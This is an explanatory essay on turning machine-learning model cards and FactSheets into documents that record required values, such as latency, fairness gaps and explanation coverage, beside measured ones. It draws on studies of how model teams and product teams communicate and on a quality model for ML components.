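# Extending model cards to cover fairness, explainability and latency requirements

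## Model cards and model requirements

A model card is a short structured document that accompanies a trained machine-learning model and reports the model's purpose, evaluation results and limits. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from example data. Given enough labelled photographs, it can learn to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. Nobody can tell from the model's code how often it will make mistakes, or on which people, so users depend on what its makers tested and wrote down.

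*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a document of one or two pages similar to the datasheets that list an electronic component's characteristics under various test conditions. Mitchell and colleagues were most concerned about models that make more errors on some groups than on others. Commercial face-recognition systems had made far more mistakes on some groups, including darker-skinned women, and the problem surfaced only once the systems were in use. Because an overall accuracy figure hides such differences, a model card reports results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as older men.

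### The nine sections

The paper sets out nine sections for a model card and fills them in for two real models, one that detects smiling faces and one that classifies toxic comments. The smile detector example is easier to follow.

| Section | What it holds | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network (a common design for image recognition) |
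| Intended Use | Uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, details for blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change the results | Results by age group and gender; skin type, camera and lighting also relevant, but without results |
| Metrics | The measures, the reasons for choosing them, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a decision threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
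| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, why the developers chose them, how they prepared them | The test portion of CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs |
| Training Data | The same for the data the model learned from, as far as the developers can disclose it | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | The results, for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age, by gender and by the two together |
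| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Faces of public figures only; no new information about them |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests worth doing | Two gender labels only; no labels for race or skin type |

The most important results are in the Quantitative Analyses section. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than with other groups. It also missed many men who were smiling. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model would best suit applications where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, such as picking "fun moments" out of a photo collection.

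The decision threshold of 0.5 in the table is a setting inside the model, and a score above it counts as a smile. It could be misread as a limit on how many mistakes the model may make, but the card contains no such limit.

Mitchell and colleagues offered the nine sections of a model card as a starting point for others to adapt. They mentioned methods for interpreting a model's outputs only as a possible addition, and none of their prompts concerns speed or computing resources. They covered fairness much more fully, because equal error rates across groups match several mathematical definitions of it.

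The name has since spread well beyond the paper. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reported that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, shows each model's description file under the label "Model Card". The label does not guarantee that developers fill in the cards fully.

### FactSheets

Shortly before, a group at IBM Research had posted a parallel proposal, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), for documenting whole AI services. A service here is a function that customers use over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. It may contain several models. For example, a speech-to-speech translation service needs at least a speech recogniser, a translator and a speech synthesiser, and the developer who calls the service never works with any of them directly.

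The items fall into five groups: purpose, basic performance, safety, security, and lineage (the record of which data and model versions went into the service). Several cover topics that the original model card omits. The supplier states whether it measured latency (the time a request takes), throughput (how many requests the service handles in a given time) and availability. It also states whether the outputs are explainable and, if so, to whom: a machine-learning expert, a specialist in the field, or a consumer.

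Arnold and colleagues based the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which is common in telecommunications and transport. In such a declaration, a supplier gives written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements, but few requirements existed for AI services. Arnold and colleagues note that even latency and throughput had no standard measures suited to AI workloads, and that no fixed limit on a fairness measure applies in every context. So in most of the proposed items, the supplier reports what it tested and what it found.

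The paper's sample FactSheet describes a fictitious fingerprint-checking service, which a lock manufacturer uses to control entry to call centres. One answer mentions that the service must return its outputs with "small delay". Several answers later, the supplier gives an average matching time of 0.44 seconds. The FactSheet does not define "small", so readers have to guess whether 0.44 seconds qualifies. It probably does for an employee waiting at a door, but an average does not show how long the slowest matches take.

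### What makes a statement a requirement

"Small delay" is a requirement, but a poor one. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) gives three senses of "requirement": a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that a system shall have, and a documented representation of either. The international standard on requirements engineering, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018), uses only the third sense. It defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need and its constraints and conditions, and a condition as a measurable circumstance in which the requirement applies.

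Under either definition, a requirement may be impossible to test. Glinz treats verifiability as a separate property, which a requirement can have to a greater or lesser degree. But an untestable requirement is of little help to people who must decide whether a model goes into a product. A narrower definition works better for them: a requirement is a statement of what a model or product must do or achieve, worded so that someone can check whether it does.

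Take an invented example. An online shop uses a model to screen card payments for fraud during checkout. The shop has set three limits:

- The 99th-percentile latency, or p99, must not exceed 100 milliseconds. The p99 is the response time that 99 of 100 requests do not exceed.
- The share of legitimate payments that the model wrongly declines may differ by at most 0.5 percentage points between two customer groups.
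- Every decline must come with three stated reasons.

The requirement that the model return a verdict on each payment is a functional requirement, because it concerns a result the software must deliver. The three limits concern how well the software delivers that result, so they are quality requirements. Engineers often call quality requirements non-functional requirements, though Glinz uses that term for constraints as well. A quality attribute is the property that a quality requirement applies to, such as response time or fairness.

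Here, as in Glinz's definition, quality means the degree to which a system satisfies the stated and implied needs of its stakeholders, so a model's quality can only be judged against what somebody needs from it. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) similarly defines a quality attribute of a model as a measurable or testable property that indicates how well the model satisfies its system-derived requirements, beyond its basic function. System-derived requirements follow from what the whole product needs. The invented shop's 100-millisecond limit, for example, comes from its checkout. A customer will wait only so long for a payment to go through, and the fraud check has to fit into the time left by the other steps.

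### Reports and requirements

For the invented fraud model, "The p99 latency was 70 ms" is a report, and "The p99 latency must not exceed 100 ms" is a requirement. Both concern the same quantity in the same unit, so a hurried reader could confuse them in a table with a column headed "latency". The 70 ms figure comes from testing and can be wrong if the test was faulty. The 100 ms figure is a limit that people agreed on. No test of the model can show that limit to be false, though it may turn out to be unwise. Retraining the model may change the measured latency, but the required limit stays the same until the product's needs change.

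Glinz notes that a specification may describe required properties or implemented ones, and gives the technical product specification as an example of the latter. Engineers have long written both kinds. The original model card describes implemented properties, as a product specification does.

Suppose the fraud model's card holds only reports. It gives a p99 latency of 70 milliseconds. It says that the model wrongly declines 1.2% of legitimate payments in one customer group and 1.6% in the other, and that 98 of 100 declines come with three reasons. All of these figures are invented too. A reader who has only the card might well think the model fast, slightly unfair and almost perfectly explained. With the required values beside them, the same figures read differently:

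| Quality attribute | Measured value (invented) | Required value (invented) | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p99 latency | 70 ms | At most 100 ms | Yes |
| Gap in wrongly declined payments | 0.4 percentage points | At most 0.5 percentage points | Yes |
| Declines with three stated reasons | 98% | 100% | No |

The figure that looked best is the one that doesn't meet this shop's requirements. The model's measured values would be the same for other shops, but whether they are good enough depends on the shop. The model would be too slow for a shop whose checkout left the fraud check only 50 milliseconds, while almost any latency would be acceptable for a shop that screened its orders overnight.

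This problem arises within a single card for the smile detector. The card reports error rates between 4% and 14%, and its intended uses include both photo sorting and help for blind people. A wrong label in a photo album does little harm, but a blind user who relies on the label to understand a picture may need a much lower error rate.

In fairness to the original design, Mitchell and colleagues were writing for developers who release a model to users they will never meet. Such a developer cannot know every user's limits, and a user who knows their own can hold the reported figures up against them. The gap matters more when one group builds a model for one particular product. Then the limits exist, or ought to, and the people who need them may be in different teams. (Whether the card is the right place for them is disputed.)

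### Two teams and the word "performance"

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) draws on interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. In the paper, "product" means the whole system an end user would use, of which the model may be a small part or nearly everything. Teams are named by their main responsibility, so the model team trains the model and the product team builds and runs the software that uses it.

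In one of the organisations described, a small team was building a quality-control tool for its own production process and had four data scientists at another company develop the model. The data scientists delivered a model that the tool could call through an API, and contact between the two sides was distant and rather formal. In another organisation, the division fell within a single team of eight that built a health product. Its one data scientist felt somewhat isolated. The terms "model team" and "product team" therefore refer to responsibilities, and one person can hold both.

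Ideally, the product and model teams share a set of model requirements, which are the goals and constraints that the product places on the model, such as expected accuracy and latency, the target domain and the available data. Without them, the model team has no criterion for when to stop improving the model, and interviewees from model teams told Nahar and Lewis that they had difficulty deciding by themselves when a model was good enough. In the invented shop, the model team might catch more fraud with a larger model that takes longer to run. Whether to make that trade depends on the 100-millisecond limit, which comes from the checkout. The product team knows the checkout, but the model team may never have seen it.

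Inconsistent use of the word "performance" is another obstacle. Data scientists may use it to mean a model's prediction accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean response time. Mitchell and colleagues' performance measures are error rates and similar scores, whereas Glinz's performance requirements concern timing, speed, volume, capacity or throughput. Arnold and colleagues list both accuracy and latency under "Basic Performance".

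If the invented shop's project plan says "the fraud model must meet its performance target", the model team will read this as a demand to catch more fraud, and the product team as a demand to answer in time. Both can sign the plan without noticing the disagreement until somebody connects the model to the checkout. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), the international standard on quality requirements, warns more generally that stakeholders may interpret, implement and evaluate an unclear quality requirement differently, which can result in poor systems and costly rework. The plan can easily avoid this problem by replacing "performance" with a specific measure, such as "p99 latency" or "share of legitimate payments declined".

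### Three questions

Nahar and Lewis suggested that teams could use model cards and FactSheets as a starting point for documenting model requirements. Their suggestion raises three questions:

1. Can a model card, or a format like it, record what a model must achieve in fairness, explainability, latency and resource use, with the required value next to the measured one?
2. What should each added entry say, so that both teams read it the same way and can check it?
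3. Does writing the requirements down help the people who build a model and the people who build a product around it to understand each other?

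## Whether written requirements help teams understand each other

Writing requirements down takes time that a team could spend on the product. Glinz (2015) states in *Requirements Engineering I*, a set of lecture slides, that requirements work by itself only costs money and that its economic benefits are nearly always indirect. These benefits come from avoiding errors and rework.

A team therefore has to decide first whether a formal document is worth having. Suppose the two teams at the invented shop need 20 working hours to agree on their three limits, write them down and keep them current, and that a misunderstanding about any limit would take 200 hours to repair. The document then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of such a misunderstanding by more than ten percentage points. The teams can estimate the hours fairly well, but it is much harder to estimate how far a document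 lowers the risk, and the research helps only indirectly.

### What model teams receive

Nahar and Lewis's interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations are the broadest evidence on how teams manage without such documents. Of the interviewees, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and nine on software engineering. The rest included managers, operations staff and domain experts. Most were deliberately chosen from outside the largest technology companies. Some organisations worked out the requirements for the model first, while others started with those for the product.

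| Way of working | Organisations | Where the requirements come from |
|---|---|---|
| Model-first | 13 | The model team builds a model, and its abilities shape the product's requirements |
| Product-first | 13 | A product, often an existing one, determines what the model must do |
| Parallel | 2 | Both teams work at the same time, in no clear order |

In model-first organisations with separate teams, the product team joined late and had little bargaining power. The model team might get some data and a request to predict something accurately, with no further context. Product-first organisations knew what the product needed before anyone trained a model, but they often didn't turn that knowledge into clear requirements for the model. One model team never learned exactly which domain its model was for, so it couldn't decide which data to include. Elsewhere, a project manager wanted to claim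 that a model produced no false positives. In the invented shop, that would mean promising never to decline a legitimate payment.

The requirements that did reach model teams mostly concerned some form of accuracy. Data security and privacy requirements were also common, because data owners or the law required them. Three interviewees reported latency limits, and one of them also had a memory limit. Two reported fairness requirements, while nine said fairness was not yet a concern for them. Nahar and Lewis are not quite consistent on explainability. They list it among the constraints that product-first organisations often set, but they found no model team that had received such a requirement.

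Teams tend not to test a quality when no requirement covers it. Model teams without requirements for latency, memory or fairness usually did not feel responsible for testing them. Two interviewees said that ignoring qualities such as latency or scalability had caused integration and operation problems in their projects.

Most of the organisations gathered requirements informally and rarely documented them well. Eight interviewees, from seven organisations, said that more formal requirements documents helped the product and model sides understand each other. The suggestion to start from model cards and FactSheets is based on this evidence. Nahar and Lewis also recommended checklists, so that teams would at least consider qualities such as fairness and explainability.

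Interviews like these can show that a problem exists and how it comes about, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Only two of the 45 people interviewed had fairness requirements, and that proportion may not hold across the industry because the 45 are not a random sample. The sample contains few managers and no clients, several organisations contributed a single person, and developers on government projects declined more often than others.

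Eight favourable opinions also do not measure an effect. The other 37 interviewees did not necessarily disagree, since semi-structured interviews follow what each interviewee brings up. Organisations that document their requirements may well be better run in other ways, so their teams might have understood each other anyway. Ten interviewees later commented on a draft of the paper and broadly agreed with it, which supports its description but is little evidence that the remedy works.

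### A project that did write things down

*On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues, 2024) looks more closely at what documents did for a team on one project in Rio de Janeiro. The team built a system that helps people settle legal disputes without going to trial. The system's model proposes settlements for consumer complaints against an electric power company. Six software engineers and two data scientists worked in separate squads, and the researchers interviewed two people from each profession.

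The project began with requirements such as "the model needs to be fast". One data scientist recalled that what people wanted did not match what was possible, and that many meetings followed. The team kept records, including a flowchart of the model's rules and minutes of its meetings. It once had to go back to the minutes to prove that it had made certain decisions. Early reports also helped a data scientist who joined later to learn the business quickly. But a software engineer who joined midway didn't know that useful documents existed, so he learned by asking.

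The engineers had documented the model's inputs and the data scientists its outputs, but neither group kept its part properly up to date as the system changed. One engineer said they discovered changes when components stopped working. The data scientists had to build workarounds for input in the wrong format. Although the API was well defined, the engineers described the model as a "black box", and things that were obvious to the data scientists remained unclear to the engineers.

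Busquim and colleagues recommend clear requirements specifications but also frequent contact between the two professions. Four interviews on one project are too few to establish how often documents become outdated, but they do show that the 20 hours in the invented calculation have to include maintenance, probably for as long as the product is in use.

### Where practitioners value documentation

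Busquim and Lima (2024), in *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, asked which tasks documentation helps the two professions do together. Of the fourteen practitioners they invited, five data scientists and two software engineers accepted. The participants met online in two groups, of three and four people, for 75 minutes each. They voted on six recommendations from earlier research, separately for each of seven tasks, and then discussed their votes. One recommendation was to document product requirements, system architecture and APIs wherever the two professions' work meets.

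| Task | Agreed | Partly agreed | Partly disagreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining access to data | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Selecting data | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Evaluating the model | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Storing the model and its files | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Making the model available to other components | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrating the model | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploying the model | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

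The participants valued documentation most where the model connects to the rest of the software. One data scientist gave the example of a requirement for extremely low latency. If it is written down and somebody proposes a very slow approach, everyone can see that the model isn't ready for production.

The vote on evaluation was only four to three, although evaluation is the task closest to an extended model card, which lists measured values beside required ones. Several participants thought evaluation concerned only the data scientists. One data scientist disagreed, sensibly arguing that people evaluate a model against its documented requirements.

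The split is somewhat suspect, though, because participants could see each other's votes, which Busquim and Lima acknowledge can lead people to conform. On evaluation, data access and data selection, all three members of one group took one side and all four members of the other took the opposite side, so the seven votes on each task may amount to little more than two independent opinions. The recommendation also combined requirements with APIs and architecture, so some of the enthusiasm about integration may have been for API documentation alone.

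Across all tasks, practitioners fully agreed with the recommendation to define who does what in 47 of 49 votes, compared with 20 of 49 for documentation. A requirements document can also record responsibilities. If the invented shop's document gives a latency limit but doesn't assign anyone to test it, it omits the part that these practitioners cared about most.

### Said and unsaid understanding

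Shared understanding is the degree to which people in different roles mean the same thing by a requirement and expect the same result. *A Case Study of Building Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements* (2022) cites a definition in which people who share an understanding can predict what their colleagues will do. A common vocabulary is only part of this. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) treats it as valuable but distinguishes it from a common interpretation of what the words refer to.

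Teams had trouble understanding each other's requirements before machine learning. Fricker and Glinz, in *Comparison of Requirements Hand-Off, Analysis, and Negotiation*, note that software companies often split requirements work between product management and development. This uses each side's knowledge well, but the two sides have trouble understanding each other.

Martin Glinz and Samuel Fricker also devised a simple model of shared understanding, summarised in *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering* (Werner, Li and colleagues, 2020). Understanding can be explicit or implicit, and true or false. It is false when people believe they agree but don't. The invented fraud model can illustrate each combination.

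| | The teams really agree | The teams only think they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The document has a p99 limit of 100 ms, timed from the checkout's request to the reply, and both teams time it that way | The document has a limit of "100 ms"; the model team times the model alone, and the product team includes the network |
| Implicit | Nobody mentions that the model must handle refunds correctly, and both teams take it for granted | Nobody defines "fast"; the model team has one second in mind, and the product team a tenth of a second |

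Glinz and Fricker also describe dark information, which is relevant information that nobody has noticed. For example, neither team in the shop may have thought about the traffic on the first day of a sale.

Leaving things unsaid is often efficient. In *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out that people communicate well without spelling everything out, as long as they understand the unsaid part in the same way. Agile projects, which work in short cycles with frequent feedback, often depend on this. Glinz (2018) notes in *Requirements Engineering I* that they tend to use short user stories, acceptance criteria and implicit shared understanding instead of a comprehensive specification.

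Unstated assumptions are risky because nobody can inspect them. *Continuously Managing NFRs* (2021), a study of non-functional requirements in companies that release software continuously, found that often only one or two people, typically founders or early employees, knew these requirements. The company loses that knowledge if they leave.

Writing an assumption down lets people object to it, but doesn't ensure that they all read it the same way. The same study found that people who worked in separate roles had difficulty understanding even the written material. Nahar and Lewis heard of several labelling companies that received the same specification but disagreed widely on the labels because it was not clear enough. So the wording matters, and a document with the limit "100 ms" might even do harm if it stops the two teams from asking each other what the limit covers.

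### Model cards as boundary objects

Nahar and Lewis suggest that theories of boundary objects could help in designing better documents for these teams. A boundary object is a document or other item that groups with different expertise can each use for their own purposes while still referring to the same thing. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) write in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* that prototypes commonly play this role in conventional software development. For example, a designer can watch users struggle with a prototype while an engineer works out what it would take to build.

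An extended model card could do the same job. The invented shop's model and product teams could both use its latency row without having each other's training. The model team would learn from it how large the model can be, and the product team would learn how much of the checkout time the fraud check will take.

According to research reviewed by Subramonyam and colleagues, flexibility of interpretation is one characteristic of an effective boundary object. In a requirement, that flexibility is useful only up to a point. The two teams may use the 100-millisecond figure for different purposes, but they have to start and stop timing at the same moments.

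Sometimes the groups have not yet settled where one's work ends and the other's begins. Researchers call the materials people use to work out this boundary "boundary negotiation artefacts". An early draft of a requirements document is one example. Its latency limit may be wrong, but the draft is still useful because the product team can correct it.

### What misunderstandings cost

Werner and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm. They worked with three companies of 40 to 100 employees, in crowdsourcing, e-commerce and online content. They picked out 348 tasks that looked like rework from 2,522 recently closed development tasks, where rework means extra work to fix something people had understood poorly the first time. They had time to discuss 174 of these with the companies, which confirmed 41 as rework caused by a lack of shared understanding of a quality requirement.

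A developer and a manager at each company then reviewed that company's tasks with the researchers. They judged 78% of the misunderstandings avoidable. Werner and colleagues call the remaining 22% essential, meaning that nobody could have known better beforehand and the team learned something from the mistake.

A fast pace of change played a part in 33 of the 41 tasks, missing knowledge of the business in 29 and inadequate communication in 15. To prevent such problems, participants suggested shared development standards for 22 tasks and better communication and documentation for 19. At one company, a contractor had worked alone and left no documentation, which caused major maintenance problems. A manager thought better coordination would have prevented them.

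If the undiscussed half of the 348 tasks resembled the discussed half, about 80 of the 2,522 tasks, or 3%, were rework of this kind. This is a rough minimum, because the search relied on keywords such as "refactor" and on references to earlier tasks, and probably missed some rework. The estimate also counts all tasks equally, though they vary enormously in size. Still, it suggests that a requirements document can prevent only a limited amount of waste, and that a team should keep the document short.

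The finding that 78% was avoidable also needs some caution, because people looking back at a mistake easily see how they could have prevented it. The count of 19 tasks covers both documentation and communication in general, so nobody can tell how many a document alone would have prevented. The qualities that came up most were reliability, maintainability, usability and extensibility, in ordinary software. Whether fairness or explainability would cause more or less rework is unknown, though there is no obvious reason people would find them easier to agree on.

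### The case against relying on documents

Written specifications have caused problems when one team finished them without the other. Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners in 14 organisations about how interface designers and AI engineers work together, and several complained about such specifications. One AI team developed a detailed scheme for tagging media content and then handed it to a designer to fit into a voice assistant. The labels meant little to users and clashed with the constraints of a voice interface, so the model needed extensive rework and retraining. An engineer elsewhere complained that designers had handed over a very detailed document to implement, and that it bore no relation to how anyone would build the software.

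More successful teams delayed final commitments and exchanged unfinished material. Designers gave engineers raw user data and storyboards. A data scientist gave domain experts a spreadsheet of the model's rules so they could add corrections. Subramonyam and colleagues call such materials leaky abstractions because they expose details that a clean interface between two teams would hide.

One interviewee explained how this changes a requirement. A designer might ask for a model that recognises ten facial expressions. Testing shows that the model barely recognises three of them, so the team drops those and offers two others the designer had not considered. Treating the ten expressions as fixed would probably have led to a bad feature or a quarrel.

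This uncertainty is normal in machine learning, because nobody knows how well a model can do on a dataset until they have trained one. In a model-first organisation, the product itself may still be vague at that point. A limit written on the first day may be little more than a guess, and people may defend it once it is in a document.

Even a mature specification leaves things out. Nahar and Lewis note from older research on software design that interfaces are rarely fully specified, and people look for the missing information. The engineers on the court project had a clear API but still couldn't tell whether they were requesting the right data for the model.

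### Replies to the objections

Some requirements are much more uncertain than others. Until the invented shop has trained a fraud model, it can't know whether it can achieve a gap of 0.5 percentage points in wrongly declined payments and still catch a decent share of fraud. But the product team can measure, before any training, how much time the checkout leaves for the fraud check. The shop could therefore record the latency limit as firm from the start and the fairness limit as provisional, with a review date. Without a written provisional limit, the model team would probably choose one itself, perhaps without noticing.

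Teams have good reason to talk as well, since a document will be incomplete, but it still helps to write down the limits people already know. One data scientist in the focus groups described a business owner who asks for a certain accuracy and latency. The data scientist may know how to reach the accuracy but needs a software engineer to judge whether the available machines can deliver the latency. If the latency limit is written down, the two of them have a reason to discuss it early.

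Most leaky abstractions are documents, such as spreadsheets, storyboards and annotated sketches, which let the other group see and change the information. The findings of Subramonyam and colleagues are strong evidence against a specification that one group completes and hands over, but much weaker evidence against a draft that both groups edit. Like the evidence in favour of documents, these findings are limited because they rely on practitioners' accounts of what worked.

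The risk that a document goes out of date is harder to address, and an out-of-date limit can be worse than none because readers trust it. Automated tests help somewhat. Werner and colleagues regard tests as a form of shared understanding that anyone can read, run or change, and they argue that even imperfect tests make people aware that a quality matters. If the shop has a test that fails whenever the p99 latency exceeds 100 milliseconds, nobody can relax the limit in practice without editing the test. A requirement for useful explanations is much harder to protect in this way.

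Some researchers favour a more formal approach. Wu (2024), in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, interviewed 11 practitioners from nine companies about the V-Model, a systems engineering process. Teams using it work down from the needs of the whole system to the requirements of each component, then build back up, testing at each level. Wu concluded that the process takes extra effort but suits several of the collaboration problems practitioners face, partly because it sets clear boundaries between components and responsibilities. It is known to slow delivery and handle changing requirements poorly, which are serious weaknesses for exploratory work. The participants came from Wu's extended network, and the conclusion rests on their judgement of how well the process fits.

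The case for a written document is strongest when the teams work apart and the product already imposes firm limits, as in the quality-control project that bought its model from another company. A few people who sit together and are still finding out whether a model is possible can reasonably wait, as long as they write the limits down before others start to build on their work. For most teams in between, a page of limits with an owner and a review date takes little enough work to be worth trying on the present evidence, but a long specification takes too much.

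### The missing comparison

None of the studies described above compares teams that had such documents with similar teams that did not. Werner and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no one had empirically measured the effect of shared understanding of quality requirements. Busquim and Lima called for studies that apply the recommendations in practice and monitor teams' productivity.

To settle the question, a study would have to assign projects at random, because teams that choose to write documents differ from teams that don't. It would also need three groups, because people have to meet and talk to fill in a requirements document, and the talking alone may produce any benefit. One group of projects would carry on as usual, a second would hold a meeting with a checklist of qualities but keep no document, and a third would hold the same meeting and write down the required values.

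Some weeks later, the researchers would separately ask members of the model team and the product team what the latency limit is, where timing starts, who tests it, and what happens if the model misses it. People who share an understanding should give the same answers, even about cases the document does not cover. The questions would also reveal when both teams say "100 ms" but mean different things. *Measuring Shared Understanding in Software Design Teams* addresses a similar measurement problem for system designs, which colleagues must understand in the same way if they are to work independently and still fit their parts together.

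The study would need to measure time as well as better answers, because documents take up a team's time. The researchers would record how long each project spent on meetings and documents, and have raters who don't know which group a project belongs to count the hours of later rework. The study would continue until at least one requirement had changed, since a document that works well at first may mislead people months later.

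Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups (half a standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level), researchers would need about 64 projects per group, or 192 for all three groups. Student teams would be easier to recruit, and a trial with them could at least compare the meeting with the document. But student projects usually end before anyone has to work with an outdated requirement.

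## Choosing the qualities and stating them as testable requirements

A page of limits has room for perhaps half a dozen requirements, but a model has dozens of qualities that somebody might care about. A team therefore has to choose the few that matter for its product and write them as requirements that are hard to misread.

### From 163 attributes to 30

Software engineers often start from a quality model, a structured list of quality attributes with definitions, not a trained model. In February 2026, Grace Lewis, who also worked on the interviews at 28 organisations, published a quality model for machine learning with colleagues, *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*.

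They copied 163 attributes word for word from three international standards and two studies, one from the travel company Booking.com and one from researchers in Gothenburg. Four people, two with a background in software and two in data science, then sorted the attributes like cards, grouping those with the same meaning. This left 80 groups, because the sources often had different names for the same thing.

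For each group, the four asked where somebody could test it:

- Can a developer test it on the model?
- Does it belong to the product, but put a limit on the model?
- Can people test it only on the whole product?

They judged 44 groups testable on the model. Of these, 40 also reflected a need of the product, including fairness and response time. Another 25 groups put limits on the model although nobody can test them there, and ten concerned the product alone. (That makes 79, so the published counts leave out one group.)

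"Model" here is shorthand for a machine-learning component, whose attributes Lewis and colleagues classified. The component also includes the software that prepares the model's input and any software that converts its output. The difference could matter to the invented shop because looking up a card's recent purchases may take longer than the model's own calculation, and the customer waits for both.

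The four sorters agreed only moderately at first, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved their disagreements by discussion. Another team would probably have sorted some items differently.

They then wrote definitions for the 44 testable groups and merged them further. They dropped "trustworthiness" because it combines several other attributes. The final list has 30 attributes in seven categories, shown here with questions for the invented shop.

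| Category | Attributes | A question for the shop (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | Analysability, monitorability, testability, understandability | Will staff notice if the model suddenly declines more payments? |
| Confidence | Explainability, functional correctness, interpretability | How much fraud must the model catch? |
| Consistency | Repeatability, reproducibility | Does the same payment get the same verdict twice? |
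| Continued operation | Deployability, reliability, resilience, resource utilisation, robustness, time behaviour | How long may a verdict take? |
| Maintenance and evolution | Domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability | Can the team retrain the model when fraudsters change tactics? |
| Responsible AI | Compliance, fairness, inclusivity, and consideration of economic, health and safety, and societal and ethical risks | Does the model wrongly decline one group's payments more often? |
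| Security and privacy | Privacy, resistance to malicious use | Can a fraudster find a way past the model by trial and error? |

In *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, De Martino and Palomba (2023) reviewed 69 research papers and also identified 30 requirements, but grouped them into six classes. The matching totals are probably a coincidence, since the number depends on how finely one divides the attributes. A team can use either list as a checklist without having to write a requirement for every item.

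### Attributes that belong to the product

Co-existence is one attribute that a model team cannot test. It means that a product works efficiently while sharing its environment and resources with other products, without harming them. Suppose the invented shop runs its fraud check on the same servers as its product search. The model team doesn't have the search software, so it can't test whether the fraud model slows searches down. But it can keep the model within a memory limit that the product team works out.

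It is less clear whether scalability, the ability to handle growing demand, belongs on the card. All four sorters treated it as mainly a property of the product and removed it early, but practitioners who later saw the list noticed its absence. Lewis and colleagues replied that a scalability test mostly examines the servers and the overall design. The model contributes by being fast and easy to run in several copies. So for the first day of a sale, the shop's card should give a response time at a stated level of traffic, while "the model must scale" belongs in the product's requirements, if anywhere.

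The same distinction is the basis for their criticism of the international standards. ISO/IEC 25010 is the general quality model for software products. Its nine characteristics, as listed in arc42's short online summary *ISO/IEC 25059*, are functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Each has sub-characteristics, and ISO (2023) added scalability to them in the latest revision.

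A separate standard, ISO/IEC 25059, adapts this model to AI systems. Its first edition (ISO, 2023) adds qualities such as robustness, transparency and user controllability. It also redefines functional correctness, because machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in every case. Lewis and colleagues object that the standard mixes attributes of the whole system with attributes of the model, so a model developer who uses it will find many items that they cannot verify by testing the model.

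They are right about the model developer, but the standard covers AI systems and was not meant as a list for models. A product team may well prefer it. The standard also presents its characteristics as a checklist teams can use to see whether their requirements are complete. But neither fairness nor explainability has its own heading among the entries it adds, so a team that relied on those headings alone could easily overlook both.

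ISO lists a second edition as under development, and voting on the draft closed in March 2026. The draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), adds environmental sustainability and a set of characteristics for AI services. Its headings still concern systems and services, so the objection applies to it too.

### What practitioners test and what they value

In August and September 2025, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners from organisations that included a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large company. They asked the participants which properties they test, then showed them the list of 30 properties. The participants gave 128 answers.

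| Property | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Predictive quality, such as accuracy | 24 |
| Inference quality | 8 |
| Latency | 7 |
| Bias | 7 |
| Scalability | 5 |
| Resource usage | 3 |
| Throughput | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Explainability | 2 |
| Interpretability | 2 |

Lewis and colleagues concluded that testing today concentrates on prediction quality. That is probably true, but their question was a poor way to find out because it asked what participants "do (or should)" usually test. The answers therefore mix what participants test with what they think they should test. One person could also contribute several mentions by naming several measures of accuracy.

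Participants then rated how important and how difficult it was to test each of the 30 attributes. They rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important. Explainability was among the five least important, along with domain adaptability, portability, replaceability and reusability. It was also among the five hardest to test. Ratings were mixed for fairness and several other attributes in the Responsible AI category, which received the most votes for "not important".

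Lewis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the Responsible AI ratings. Participants may have thought that such difficult tests weren't worth the effort, or assumed that someone handles these matters earlier, during data collection. The survey results don't show which reason applies. Better test methods would help with the first. For the second, someone should check whether the people collecting the data know that they are responsible for fairness.

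Response time and resource use were among the five easiest attributes to test. Few of the model teams in Nahar and Lewis's interviews had received limits for them, so these are probably the entries that would take a team the least effort to add first.

These rankings are a poor basis for choosing requirements. The 22 participants were invited, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points for a result of 50%. More than half of them had done no more than read about quality attributes. The participants also rated importance in general, whereas a requirement depends on the product.

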